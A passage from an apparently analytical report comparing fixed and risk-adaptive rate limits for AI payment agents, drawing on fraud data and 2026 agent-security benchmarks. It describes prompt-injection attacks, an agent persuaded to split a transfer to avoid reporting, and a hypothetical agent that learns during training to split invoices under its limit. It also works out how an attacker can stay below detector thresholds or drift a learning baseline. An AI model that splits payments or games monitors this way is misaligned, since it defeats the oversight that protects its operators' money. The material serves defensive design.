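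The second adjustment is slow. A firm must notify its regulator when it exceeds a reference rate, but it can keep using that band until it has exceeded the rate for two consecutive quarters. A criminal who finds a weakness in the firm's risk analysis could exploit it for six months before the ceiling falls. The firm would normally react sooner, since it may have to refund the losses.

The fraud rate also covers all of a firm's online payments of the same type, including the ones it authenticates. Suppose a firm handles €100 million of card payments. It exempts €20 million, with a fraud rate of 0.2%, and authenticates €80 million, with a fraud rate of 0.02%. Total fraud is €40,000 + €16,000 = €56,000, or 0.056%, so the firm stays in the €250 band even though its exempt payments have ten times the fraud rate of the others. A firm close to a boundary has a reason to stay just under it, for example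 by authenticating more payments toward the end of a quarter.

The UK's contactless fraud rate is fairly low on this scale. At 1.3p per £100, or 0.013%, it would fall in the €250 band, as would the 3p rate implied by the FCA's 131% increase. But the EU chose its bands for online payments, where fraud is more common, so a reference rate for contactless cards would probably need to be lower to have any effect.

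### Why the exemptions are hard to compare

The EU also has fixed exemptions. One covers contactless payments of up to €50 each, with a cumulative limit of €150 or five taps. Another covers online payments of up to €30 each, with a cumulative limit of €100 or five payments in a row. Firms use the fixed and risk-based exemptions side by side, but comparing fraud under them may not show which kind of limit works better.

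The EU's banking regulator and the European Central Bank published a joint report on payment fraud in December 2025 (EBA, 2025). Fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Payments with strong authentication generally had less fraud, especially card payments. Newer frauds often target payments exempt from strong authentication, or trick customers into authenticating payments.

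The EBA also found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Authentication probably explains part of this gap. But thieves may prefer foreign shops for other reasons, such as a lower risk of arrest, so the gap doesn't measure how well authentication works.

Comparing the exemptions' fraud rates with each other can also mislead, because the exemptions cover different kinds of payment. Suppose that without any limits, fraud would be 0.2% of online payments and 0.02% of contactless ones. If risk analysis halves online fraud and a fixed contactless limit has no effect, the rates are 0.1% and 0.02%. The fixed limit then looks five times as safe, although it prevented no fraud.

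Selection can also make the risk-based exemption look better than it is, because firms use it only for payments that already look safe, while a fixed exemption can cover any payment under the limit. A low fraud rate among exempt payments is therefore impressive only if the firm exempts many payments. A firm that exempted only the safest 1% of its online payments would have very little fraud among them, but it would still interrupt the other 99%.

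A bank could run a fairer test by randomly assigning half of its cards to the £300 limit and the other half to a risk score, tuned so that customers in both groups had to enter a PIN equally often. The difference in losses would then show which limit stops more theft. The bank would need many cards, because contactless fraud in the UK averages only about 30p per card a year. Fraud on a million cards would total roughly £300,000 a year, which might be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

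## Which limits catch more harm in tests on AI agents

Tests on AI agents avoid some of the problems of card fraud data because researchers plant the attacks themselves, so they know which actions are harmful, and can repeat the same tasks with and without a limit. Two studies from autumn 2026 provide most of the evidence. One tests RATION, the security system whose activity thresholds were described earlier, and the other tests fraud checks on agents that make very small payments.

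### How RATION sets limits for a task

Du and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, released their results in October 2026. Before each task, RATION builds a set of limits from the user's request and from records of similar past tasks.

A language model reads the request and turns any limits in it into rules that ordinary software can enforce. A rule can list permitted values, such as one email recipient, or set a maximum for a single action or for the whole task. Suppose the company tells its payments agent to pay 40 named suppliers no more than $50 each. The rules would restrict the payees, the size of each payment and the number of payments, and the software would block a 41st payment even if it looked normal. The model has instructions not to add limits the user didn't state, so "pay the approved invoices" would produce no cap on the number of payments.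 If the model twice returns rules the software can't use, the task goes ahead without them.

RATION instead bases its limits on past tasks. It allows only the tools that agents used in earlier tasks of the same type, and it applies the 95th-percentile activity thresholds described earlier, which rise by half after each pause. During a pause, a message tells the agent to reread the user's request and either drop the action or propose it again. The second attempt will usually go through because the threshold has risen, so the pause stops an attack only if the agent drops the action.

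When there are fewer than 20 past tasks of a type, the 95th percentile is the highest value on record. If a new harmless task resembles n earlier ones, the chance that its value exceeds all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 5% with 19 past tasks and 20% with four. An agent with a short history may therefore be paused on far more than 5% of its harmless tasks.

### What each kind of limit added

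Du and colleagues report two main measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's request, measured with and without attacks. A limit can score very well on one measure and very badly on the other. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended shopping, coding-site and everyday tasks, a defence that gave the agent a fixed set of tools reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

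The most useful experiment switches on RATION's limits one kind at a time. The table shows the results on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks from DTap, a larger benchmark that covers 14 areas of work.

| Limits in force | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack | DTap telecom: attack success | DTap telecom: utility under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
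| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| Plus limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Plus tools used in similar past tasks | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus learned activity thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

Limits derived from the user's request accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, they reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%. Utility also rose, probably because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's instructions is more likely to finish the user's task. The limits on totals, the closest thing in the test to a fixed cap on a task, stopped more than half of the attacks that the single-action limits had missed.

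The learned thresholds then stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn, but utility under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In every 100 attacked runs, they prevented four or five successful attacks and left about six more user requests unfinished. The thresholds therefore reduce total harm only if a successful attack does at least 1.4 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That is probably true for the payments agent, since the finance department can finish an incomplete batch by hand but may not recover stolen money.

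The loss in utility is uncertain. The 57.3% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and RATION averaged 58.5% over five repeats of the whole test. On the telecom tasks, the learned thresholds did not change the attack success rate, and the small rise in utility was well within the margin of error.

The measured effect of each limit also depends on the order of the steps. Du and colleagues added the learned thresholds last, when 5.9% of attacks still succeeded, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of the original 53.7% the thresholds would have stopped alone.

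### How much the threshold matters

Changing the threshold made little difference in tests by Du and colleagues, although a lower one should catch more attacks and interrupt more honest work if heavy activity is a good sign of an attack. They tried the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum. On AgentDyn, attack success was 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.0% respectively, and utility under attack stayed between 57.3% and 59.3%. The telecom results also varied little.

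One reason may be that AgentDyn has only 60 user tasks, 20 in each of its three domains. RATION sets its thresholds from four-fifths of these tasks and is tested on the rest, so the thresholds for each domain come from about 16 tasks, split among several types. With so few, the 95th percentile and the maximum are the same number. The differences between those two settings, 0.4 points in attack success and 1.8 in utility, are therefore probably due to chance, and the result for the 80th percentile is just as hard to interpret.

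In another comparison, tailoring the limits to the type of task seemed to add little. When Du and colleagues used one learned policy for each domain instead of one for each type of task, attack success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn and from 6.4% to 7.5% on the telecom tasks. Utility under attack was slightly higher with the domain-wide policy. These differences are too small to favour either version, so a company with a few dozen past tasks might do about as well with one set of thresholds for all of them.

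The quality of the history affects ordinary tasks more than security. In a further test, Du and colleagues set the thresholds and tool lists from invented requests instead of real ones. Attack success rose by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. But on the ASB benchmark, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80% to about 48%, perhaps because the invented requests used too few of the tools that the real tasks needed.

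### Where RATION works less well

Across all of DTap, RATION reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% and raised utility under attack from 65.7% to 69.1%. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. The medical tasks require diagnoses and treatment plans, and RATION checks the agent's tool calls, not whether its written answers are correct. This may explain the smaller reduction in medicine, because an agent can give a wrong diagnosis without any unusual activity.

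The AgentDyn results also depend on the choice of AI model. Du and colleagues ran that benchmark with GPT-4.1 because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted every attack without any defence. GPT-5.4 also completed 69.6% of its tasks under attack, more than GPT-4.1 did with all the limits in place. Against those attacks, replacing the model would have helped more than adding limits. Other attacks still worked on GPT-5.4 without a defence, succeeding 53.3% of the time on DTap's travel tasks.

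On the telecom tasks, Du and colleagues also tested attacks they had tuned to RATION. The strongest succeeded more often than the standard attacks, but much less often than against an undefended agent. The successful ones relied on a part of the agent's setup that RATION treats as trustworthy, and an extra check on that part stopped nearly all of them.

Activity limits may also help when there is no attacker. In a small test, agents looked for a web page that no longer existed. Without a defence, they did something unsafe in 10 of 12 tasks, usually by searching parts of the site that the user hadn't mentioned. They did so in none of the tasks with RATION and in three with the best competing defence. Du and colleagues credit the limits on accumulated activity, but they tested the whole system, so the list of allowed tools or the rules from the request may have contributed.

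### Why RATION doesn't settle the comparison

RATION's request-based limits work like fixed caps once a task begins, because they don't adjust to the agent's behavior and they block any action that would exceed them. But they change with every task, and their protection depends on a language model interpreting the request correctly, which a wallet's cap of 60 payments an hour does not require.

The learned thresholds are even harder to classify, because they stay constant until the agent exceeds them and then loosen instead of tightening. They are closer to a fixed cap with a step-up, except that the agent reconsiders the action instead of a person. The fall from 5.9% to 1.4% is therefore evidence for interrupting unusually busy agents, but weak evidence about whether reducing their allowance would work better than a constant cap.

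### Thresholds fitted to each agent's spending

The other main study, *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), is closer to the payments agent. Srivastava and Paul generated payment sessions for simulated agents and added 20 kinds of fraud. They set prices and failure rates using data on real agent payments from Gordon AI, where they work. They also wrote the detectors, which check prices, payees and duplicate charges, and compare each agent's payments with its spending history.

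They set the detectors' thresholds using only legitimate sessions, with a review budget that allowed up to 10% of those sessions to be flagged. The budget applied to the detectors' combined score. If each of seven detectors had been allowed to flag 10%, together they would have flagged 47%. On new legitimate sessions, the combined system flagged 6.5%, and two repeats with newly generated agents gave 7.6% and 7.2%.

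Recall varied greatly with the kind of fraud:

| Behaviour | Sessions tested | Sessions flagged | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 26 | 0.90 |
| Gradual escalation of payments | 26 | 23 | 0.89 |
| Structuring | 30 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Velocity (unusually frequent payments) | 37 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Overcharging by a genuine seller | 36 | 1 | 0.03 |

With about 30 sessions of each kind, the margin of error is up to ±0.19. The difference between 0.90 and 0.89 is therefore meaningless, but the gap between gradual escalation and structuring is probably real. Narrowing the margin to ±0.10 would take at least 97 sessions of each kind.

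The velocity result is poor, which matters for a study of rate limits. A detector that flagged sessions at random, at the 6.5% rate at which legitimate sessions were flagged, would catch four or more of the 37 about a fifth of the time, so the test offers little evidence that the detectors recognised unusual frequency. Frequent payments may be hard to distinguish from ordinary retries, because about a fifth of the simulated payments fail and agents retry 70% of those.

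The over-limit result is weaker evidence for learned thresholds than it seems. Each simulated agent has its own limit, between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so one cap for all agents would do badly by design. But a wallet that enforced each agent's own limit as a fixed cap should stop every over-limit payment, because this kind of fraud is defined as exceeding that limit. The learned thresholds caught 90% of these sessions and also flagged some legitimate ones. They are more useful against gradual escalation, where the warning sign is a trend in payments and a fixed cap has no effect until payments reach it.

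Checks against spending history miss many cases of overcharging, because a seller who adds 15% to 70% to the quoted price often stays within the range of honest price changes. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching many more of these cases would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. They caught every case of two other kinds, but they did so with simple tests for a mismatched identity and a duplicate charge, which don't require a judgement about normal spending.

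All the sessions are synthetic. The data behind them includes 1,068 real payments, but only six agents made them, and one made 81.6%. To guard against an unrealistically easy test, Srivastava and Paul checked that a program couldn't identify the frauds from irrelevant clues such as session length, and that the benchmark correctly ranked deliberately weakened versions of their detectors. But real thieves may behave differently from simulated ones, especially when the same people designed the simulated thieves and the detectors.

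The researchers' employer also has a commercial interest in agent payments. Their many poor results make it less likely that they exaggerated their detectors' abilities. But they also report that a widely used security scanner caught none of the four kinds of attack it could have detected in an agent's reasoning, which suggests a need for the kind of tool their company has built.

### Recall depends on the review budget

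Srivastava and Paul also refitted the same detectors to different budgets:

| Share of legitimate sessions they were willing to flag | Recall across all kinds of fraud |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.69 |

The same detectors catch from about a quarter to more than two-thirds of the fraud, depending on how many honest sessions the company is willing to interrupt. Allowing 10% of honest sessions to be interrupted instead of 5% caught no more fraud, possibly because the risk scores take only a few distinct values, so a small change in the threshold may not change which sessions are flagged.

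*StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for agents that go beyond their instructions, shows that recall can be misleading without the false alarm rate. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. One based on a language model caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. Flagging 78% of all runs at random would have caught about 78% of the harmful ones, only 8 percentage points less than the pattern detector caught.

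In the *StepShield* test, where 8.1% of runs were harmful, about 60% of the better detector's alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

### What a human review costs

Each flagged payment also needs a response. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, which is about 143 times the benchmark's median real payment of $0.007.

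According to the paper's cost table, running the detectors over the test traffic cost about $130 (the text gives $138) and protected $18 of payments. Even at $0.10 a review, the total was about $24, still more than the payments protected.

Even these figures may be too low. In the table, each extra dollar per review adds about $118 to the total, and about 118 legitimate sessions were flagged (6.5% of 1,821). The calculation therefore appears to leave out reviews of sessions that were harmful or contained a costly error. Including those would bring the number of reviews to nearly 900.

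Srivastava and Paul find that the detectors' cost equals the value of the payments they protect when the median payment is about $0.05. At a median of $5, the cost is 22% of that value, and most of that cost comes from fraud the detectors miss. They conclude that having a person review individual payments becomes affordable once agents spend dollars instead of fractions of a cent.

That conclusion is too generous for a company that rarely sees fraud. More than a fifth of the test sessions contained an attack, and comparing cost with the total value of payments doesn't show whether the reviews prevent enough loss to pay for themselves. Let c be the cost of a review, f the false alarm rate, r the recall and p the share of payments that are fraudulent. The review cost for each fraud caught is then:

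c × (1 + f(1 − p) / (r × p))

Catching one fraud costs about $16 if one payment in 100 is fraudulent, $149 if one in 1,000 is, and $1,478 if one in 10,000 is, assuming the benchmark's 6.5% false alarm rate, its overall recall of 0.44 and a cost of $1 per review. The payments agent's largest payment is $50, so reviewing its flagged payments one at a time is worthwhile only if more than about one in 330 of all its payments is fraudulent. UK card fraud, at 5.7p per £100 spent, is well below that rate.

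A review is worth much more if it stops a series of thefts. In the earlier runaway example, slowing the agent after an hour prevented up to $19,250 of losses, which would justify $1,478 of reviews. Srivastava and Paul similarly argue that, for tiny payments, a person should examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of examining each payment. The company would accept some small losses while the evidence builds up, and a fixed cap could limit them.

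### The missing head-to-head test

No published test from 2026 appears to compare a fixed cap with a risk-adaptive limit on the same AI agents at the same false alarm rate. Several come close, but each lacks part of the comparison.

The closest test, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated stock market. It tested a fixed cap on how many shares an account can offer to buy or sell at once, and a throttle that rejects new orders if the account has placed at least 20 in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them. The throttle is a simple risk-adaptive limit, because frequent cancellation can be a sign of spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price without intending to complete them.

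The cap and the throttle burdened different honest traders. The throttle reduced trading by a large market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and often replaces its orders. Its volume fell by 9% with both limits together but rose slightly with the cap alone. In hour-long sessions with both limits, it traded only a quarter of its usual volume because the throttle repeatedly shut it out. A more patient market maker lost 31% of its volume to the cap, and adding the throttle made no difference.

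Nandi and colleagues kept the throttle on whenever they searched for profitable manipulation, so their results don't show how much harm the throttle prevented and how much the fixed cap did. The looser cap reduced the manipulators' best gains by roughly 40%. Halving that cap increased the reduction to about 60% but almost completely shut out both market makers.

Nandi and colleagues compared two detectors of trading manipulation at matched false alarm rates, setting both to flag at most 5% of the legitimate sessions used for training. One used a threshold on the ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades. The other learned to combine seven features of a trader's behaviour. On new sessions, the ratio threshold caught 76% of the manipulation and wrongly flagged 23 of 500 legitimate sessions, while the learned detector caught all of it and wrongly flagged 15.

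This supports combining several signals, but the evidence has important limitations. The manipulators used the same family of strategies that the learned detector was trained on, they were scripts instead of AI agents, and the detectors raised alerts without slowing anyone. Almost all the false alarms fell on the large market maker. The learned detector flagged it in 15% of its sessions, and the ratio flagged it in 22%. Two limits with the same average false alarm rate can therefore affect honest customers very differently if one concentrates its mistakes on a single customer.

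*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a limit that adapts more directly to an agent's behaviour. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after every suspicious event. After two such events the agent can no longer change data, and after three it loses all its permissions. In one test, a system that limited only the number and duration of calls let through eight calls before its budget ran out, whereas the full system blocked all three malicious calls. But the full system also checks the purpose of each call and where its details came from, so the test doesn't show that the trust score was responsible.

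The trust score could also turn one false alarm into a shutdown. In the example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One false alarm lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes from other work to recover. If it tries the payment again before then, the system refuses and counts the refusal as another suspicious event. Two retries would lower the score to 0.27, and an agent that had done nothing wrong would lose all its permissions. Each trial included one legitimate request, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that none of the 23 settings they tried blocked it, but one request per trial can't establish a false alarm rate.

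Other studies compare fixed and adaptive controls that aren't rate limits. *ATrust* (2026) tests a filter that decides which information an agent may rely on. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, attacks succeeded 22.22% of the time when the filter judged everything against the original request, and 2.22% when it could also use information it had approved along the way. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) found that adjusting a content filter's thresholds to the subject of a conversation reduced false alarms from 15 to 3. Both results favour controls that use context, but neither study compared the controls at the same rate of false alarms.

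Researchers could build the missing test from RATION by replacing its learned thresholds with a constant cap in some runs and a limit that tightens after suspicious actions in others. They would then adjust both limits until they interrupted the same share of harmless tasks. AgentDyn's 60 harmless tasks are too few for this test. If a limit interrupted 3 of them, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. With 400, researchers could measure a 5% rate to within about two percentage points.

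## Whether agents stay just under a limit or go around it

Most of the simulated attacks in these tests followed a script, so they didn't change when they met a limit. A real attacker can respond by staying just below the level that triggers the limit (threshold avoidance) or by finding a route the limit doesn't cover. An agent may also do either without an attacker.

Suppose the payments agent is limited to $50 per payment, and its records show dozens of payments of $49. A thief who knows the limit may have chosen that amount. The agent may have learned, from past refusals or rewards during training, that $49 goes through and $60 doesn't. Or it may have split a genuine $98 invoice into two payments to get around the limit and finish its task.

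The log looks the same whether the company needs to shut out a thief, retrain an agent with a bad habit, or give an agent with a large invoice somewhere to submit it. Lowering the limit to $40 without announcing it might help identify the cause. An agent that works from habit will keep trying $49 until it learns from the refusals, while one that reads the limit from its settings will switch to $39 at once. A thief could do either, so the company would still have to check who received the money.

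### People who stay below a threshold

US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, according to *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys. Someone with $18,000 in cash can avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000, which is called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to structure transactions, attempt to do so or help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

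The offence of structuring depends on the person's purpose. A shop that takes $9,000 a day and banks it every evening commits no crime, though its deposits look like structuring. A rate limiter uses only amounts and times, so a rule that flags structuring will often flag the shop's deposits too.

Businesses also avoid crossing thresholds that would bring closer inspection. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunched just below that line. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used accounts from nearly all Spanish firms for 1999 to 2007 and estimated that the bunching firms cut their reported revenue by an average of €101,000, or 1.7%. The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, probably because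 closer monitoring would find more there.

Economists detect bunching by estimating how many firms would report each level of revenue if the threshold didn't exist, then looking for a surplus just below it. The company could do the same with its agent's payments. If there are usually about 100 payments in each $5 band, but 180 between $45 and $50, about 80 payments may have been moved below the limit. The company couldn't tell from the count which 80 were moved, but it would know that someone or something is responding to the limit.

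### Agents that split payments when asked

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether attackers could talk financial agents into breaking the rules. They built 31 simulated workplaces with working databases, so they could check what an agent did as well as what it said. The test includes 856 attacks aimed at 107 weaknesses.

In one workplace, a bank office, the agent reviews international transfers, and an attacker asks it to split a $50,000 transfer into ten of $5,000 to avoid automatic reporting. In a similar case in the paper, the attacker passed the request off as a software test and the agent split the transfer. Yang and colleagues report a 100% trigger rate for this attack. That figure comes from their analysis of typical cases and covers one pretext in one setting, so it doesn't mean that agents always agree to split transfers.

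Across all kinds of attack, the average success rate ranged from 50.0% against Qwen3-Max to 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, though newer models may resist more of them. These averages mix structuring with unrelated attacks, such as approving excessive loans. The separate average for compliance and money laundering doesn't isolate structuring either, because the paper lists the bank transfers under securities.

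An attacker who can try again is more likely to succeed than the average success rate would indicate. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 90% of attacks, but at least one of the eight attack techniques worked for 26% of the weaknesses.

Of the filters that read the conversation, Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks, at 61%, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the attacks and 44% of the legitimate requests, which is worse than guessing. A limit on the running total applies whatever pretext the attacker gives. If the bank required a human review once a customer's transfers reached $10,000 in a day, the second of ten $5,000 transfers would trigger it.

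FinVault provides evidence about agents that a person directs. It doesn't test whether an agent would split a payment without being asked.

### What an agent could learn from refusals

Training could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose developers reward the payments agent for each invoice it settles. The agent earns the reward if it splits a $98 invoice into two payments of $49, but not if it stops to ask for approval. Over many training runs, it would become more likely to split invoices, even if nobody had told it what the limit was for.

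This mechanism is plausible, but the payment studies offer little evidence of how often it happens, because they didn't train agents against a limit. Srivastava and Paul report that their detectors caught about half of the structuring sessions in their benchmark, but they leave attackers that adapt to the detectors for future work.

Their results do offer some hope for catching agents that plan their evasion in words. They tested two automated detectors on a sentence in which an agent proposed splitting a payment in three to stay under its limit. A language model scored the sentence 0.95 out of 1 for risk. A standard security scanner, which looks for attempts to make a model abandon its rules, found none and scored it zero. The language model caught 53% of all the benchmark's sessions with planned evasion and wrongly flagged about 13% of legitimate reasoning. A habit of evasion acquired in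 training might not appear in the agent's reasoning at all, and then only its payments would reveal it.

### How much extra activity fits under a limit

Recall can't show how well a limit works against an attacker who always stays below it, because it is zero by definition. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a different measure. They assume that the attacker knows the detector and its threshold, then calculate the most damage the attacker can do per unit of time without setting it off. They compare that with the average time between false alarms. At the same false alarm rate, the better detector allows less undetected damage.

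As calculated earlier, a fixed cap of 60 payments an hour lets a thief make 50 extra payments an hour on an ordinary day. Over eight hours, that is 400 payments worth $20,000.

A cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, leaves much less room. It keeps a running score of activity above the baseline. Each hour it updates the score as follows:

new score = max(0, old score + payments this hour − baseline − allowance)

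The allowance is a small excess that the detector ignores, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up in the score. Suppose the baseline is 10 payments an hour, the allowance is 2, and the detector raises an alert when the score passes 10. If the agent makes 15 payments an hour, the score rises by 3 each hour and reaches 12 in the fourth hour, which triggers an alert. If it makes 12 an hour, the score stays at zero indefinitely.

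A thief who knows this can add two payments an hour, or 16 in eight hours. The thief can also use up the threshold once, by letting the score rise to 10 and holding it there. The most that can go undetected is therefore:

extra payments ≤ threshold + allowance × hours

Over eight hours this gives 10 + 16 = 26 extra payments, worth $1,300. The bound assumes that 10 genuine payments arrive every hour. In an hour with only seven, the thief can add five and the total will still be 12.

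The formula has the same shape as the token bucket's because, while the baseline stays fixed, this CUSUM raises an alert exactly when a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains 12 an hour would run out. Setting the limit close to normal activity cuts the extra payments from 400 to 26 without the detector having to recognise theft. Like other tight caps, the detector can also flag genuine surges. In the first hour of month end, 60 genuine payments would raise the score to 48, so the baseline would have to follow the calendar, as the fixed cap did earlier.

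A CUSUM lets a thief add fewer payments than a test that looks at each hour separately, if the two have similar false alarm rates. Suppose genuine payments arrive independently and average 10 an hour. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM above would raise a false alarm about once in 200 working hours. The hourly test would need a threshold of 20 payments to have a similar rate, about once in 290 hours. A thief could then keep the count at 19, adding nine payments an hour and 72 in eight hours, compared with 26 under the CUSUM.

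Tightening the CUSUM further by reducing its allowance from 2 to 1 would prevent another eight payments ($400) a day, but it would cause a false alarm every 50 or 60 hours.

Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference on a room-sized water treatment plant. They attacked a tank's water-level sensor 20 times, each time staying below the detector's threshold. When the detector judged each reading separately, the attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented the overflow while raising about one false alarm every 170 minutes. Most of the earlier detectors they reviewed judged each reading separately.

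*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Against attacks that never raise an alarm, a CUSUM leaves a smaller lasting error than a single-reading test if the CUSUM's allowance is below the other test's threshold. In the paper's two-sensor example, the allowance is about 2, while the single-reading threshold is 4.6 for a false alarm rate of 10% and 9.2 for a rate of 1%.

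These results may not transfer fully to payments. Engineers can predict a water tank's level closely because it follows physical laws, whereas invoices depend on what suppliers and staff decide. Even in the water plant, detection sometimes only slowed the damage. When Urbina's team attacked the plant's acidity controls, their best model of the process held the attacker off for more than five minutes, compared with less than three for simpler models, but no model could prevent dangerous acidity indefinitely.

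### When the baseline learns from the attacker

Many risk-adaptive limits update their baselines automatically because a company's workload changes. This gives a patient thief a way to raise the limit. Srivastava and Paul note that a patient seller can shift a baseline built from an agent's own history.

Suppose the baseline moves 5% of the way towards each new hour's count:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.05 × (payments this hour − old baseline)

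If the thief always keeps the total two payments above the baseline, the CUSUM never raises an alert, and the baseline rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 an hour. It goes from 10 to 60 in 500 hours, about 12 weeks of eight-hour working days, and by then 60 payments an hour counts as normal.

The table shows how many extra payments a thief could make under each limit. It leaves out the one-time gain of 10 payments that a thief can get by using up the CUSUM's threshold.

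| Limit | 8 hours | 500 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cap of 60 | 400 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| CUSUM, frozen baseline | 16 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| CUSUM, learning baseline, no ceiling | 19 | 13,500 | 52,000 |
| CUSUM, learning baseline, ceiling of 60 | 19 | 13,500 | 38,500 |

The learning baseline works almost as well as the frozen one on the first day. After 1,000 hours, it has allowed more theft than the fixed cap, and the hourly rate is still rising. A ceiling stops that rise at 60 payments an hour but doesn't slow it before then.

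Moving the baseline by 1% an hour instead of 5% would slow the thief down. Reaching 60 would take 2,500 hours, and the thief would make about 3,500 extra payments in the first 500 hours. However, the detector would also adjust more slowly to honest growth.

Freezing the baseline prevents the drift, but the baseline eventually becomes outdated. If the company grows and genuine payments rise to 13 an hour, the score gains one point an hour and the CUSUM raises a false alarm every 11 hours. Staff would then have to update the baseline by hand, and they should first check where the extra payments are going, because 12 weeks of gradual theft can look like growth.

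A company can also take the baseline from something the attacker can't easily change. For overcharging, Srivastava and Paul suggest comparing a seller's price with its history outside the transaction, since a seller could shift that reference only by changing the advertised price for every buyer. Similarly, the payments agent's baseline could follow the number of purchase orders staff have approved. The thief would then have to create false orders as well as false invoices.

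### Secret, random and published thresholds

If attackers exploit limits they know, one answer is to keep the limits secret. Some evidence from drivers suggests this can work. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2022) followed more than a million cars through automatic speed cameras in a suburb of Prague. The cameras issued tickets only to cars going at least 14 km/h over the speed limit, and drivers didn't know that threshold.

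After a ticket, the share of trips on which a car exceeded the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%. Most of the drivers who slowed down drove slightly below the legal limit, not just below the higher speed that triggered a ticket. Dušek and Traxler conclude that the hidden threshold made the tickets more effective, because drivers learned that the police enforced the limit but not how much leeway they allowed.

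Repeat offenders, by contrast, slowed down only a little after the first ticket, then slowed down again after the second. A program may resemble them more than it resembles the average driver, because it can try many times and record the results exactly. If refusals carry no penalty, it can find a hidden threshold with 50 possible values in six well-chosen tests. Keeping the threshold secret is more useful if each refusal has a consequence, such as alerting someone.

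Random thresholds are less useful to test. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for a force with limited resources, and find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. The company could apply the idea by drawing a new threshold at random each hour, between 20 and 60 payments, so that a thief who found one hour's threshold would learn nothing about the next.

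If the thief brings the agent's total to 30 payments an hour, the agent has a 75% chance of staying within the limit in any given hour, but only about a 10% chance of doing so for eight hours in a row. To be sure of staying unnoticed, the thief has to keep the total to 20 payments an hour, which allows 80 extra payments in eight hours instead of 400. A fixed cap of 20 would restrict a cautious thief just as much, but it would interrupt every genuine rush of 30 payments, whereas the random threshold would interrupt a quarter of them. The fixed cap is better against a thief who doesn't care about being noticed, because the random threshold sometimes lets through a large batch.

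*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains when announcing the locations of enforcement works better than hiding them. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $1 from speeding for a mile. If the fine is $20 for each watched mile, a driver who doesn't know where the police are faces an expected fine of $2 a mile and won't speed anywhere. Announcing the locations would free drivers to speed on the other 90 miles. But if the fine is only $5, the expected fine is 50 cents a mile, so secrecy deters nobody. Announcing the locations would at least make drivers slow down on the 10 watched miles.

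Lazear applies this to school exams and concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires if the students find learning hard. In general, a weak incentive has more effect when it is concentrated on a few things people know about.

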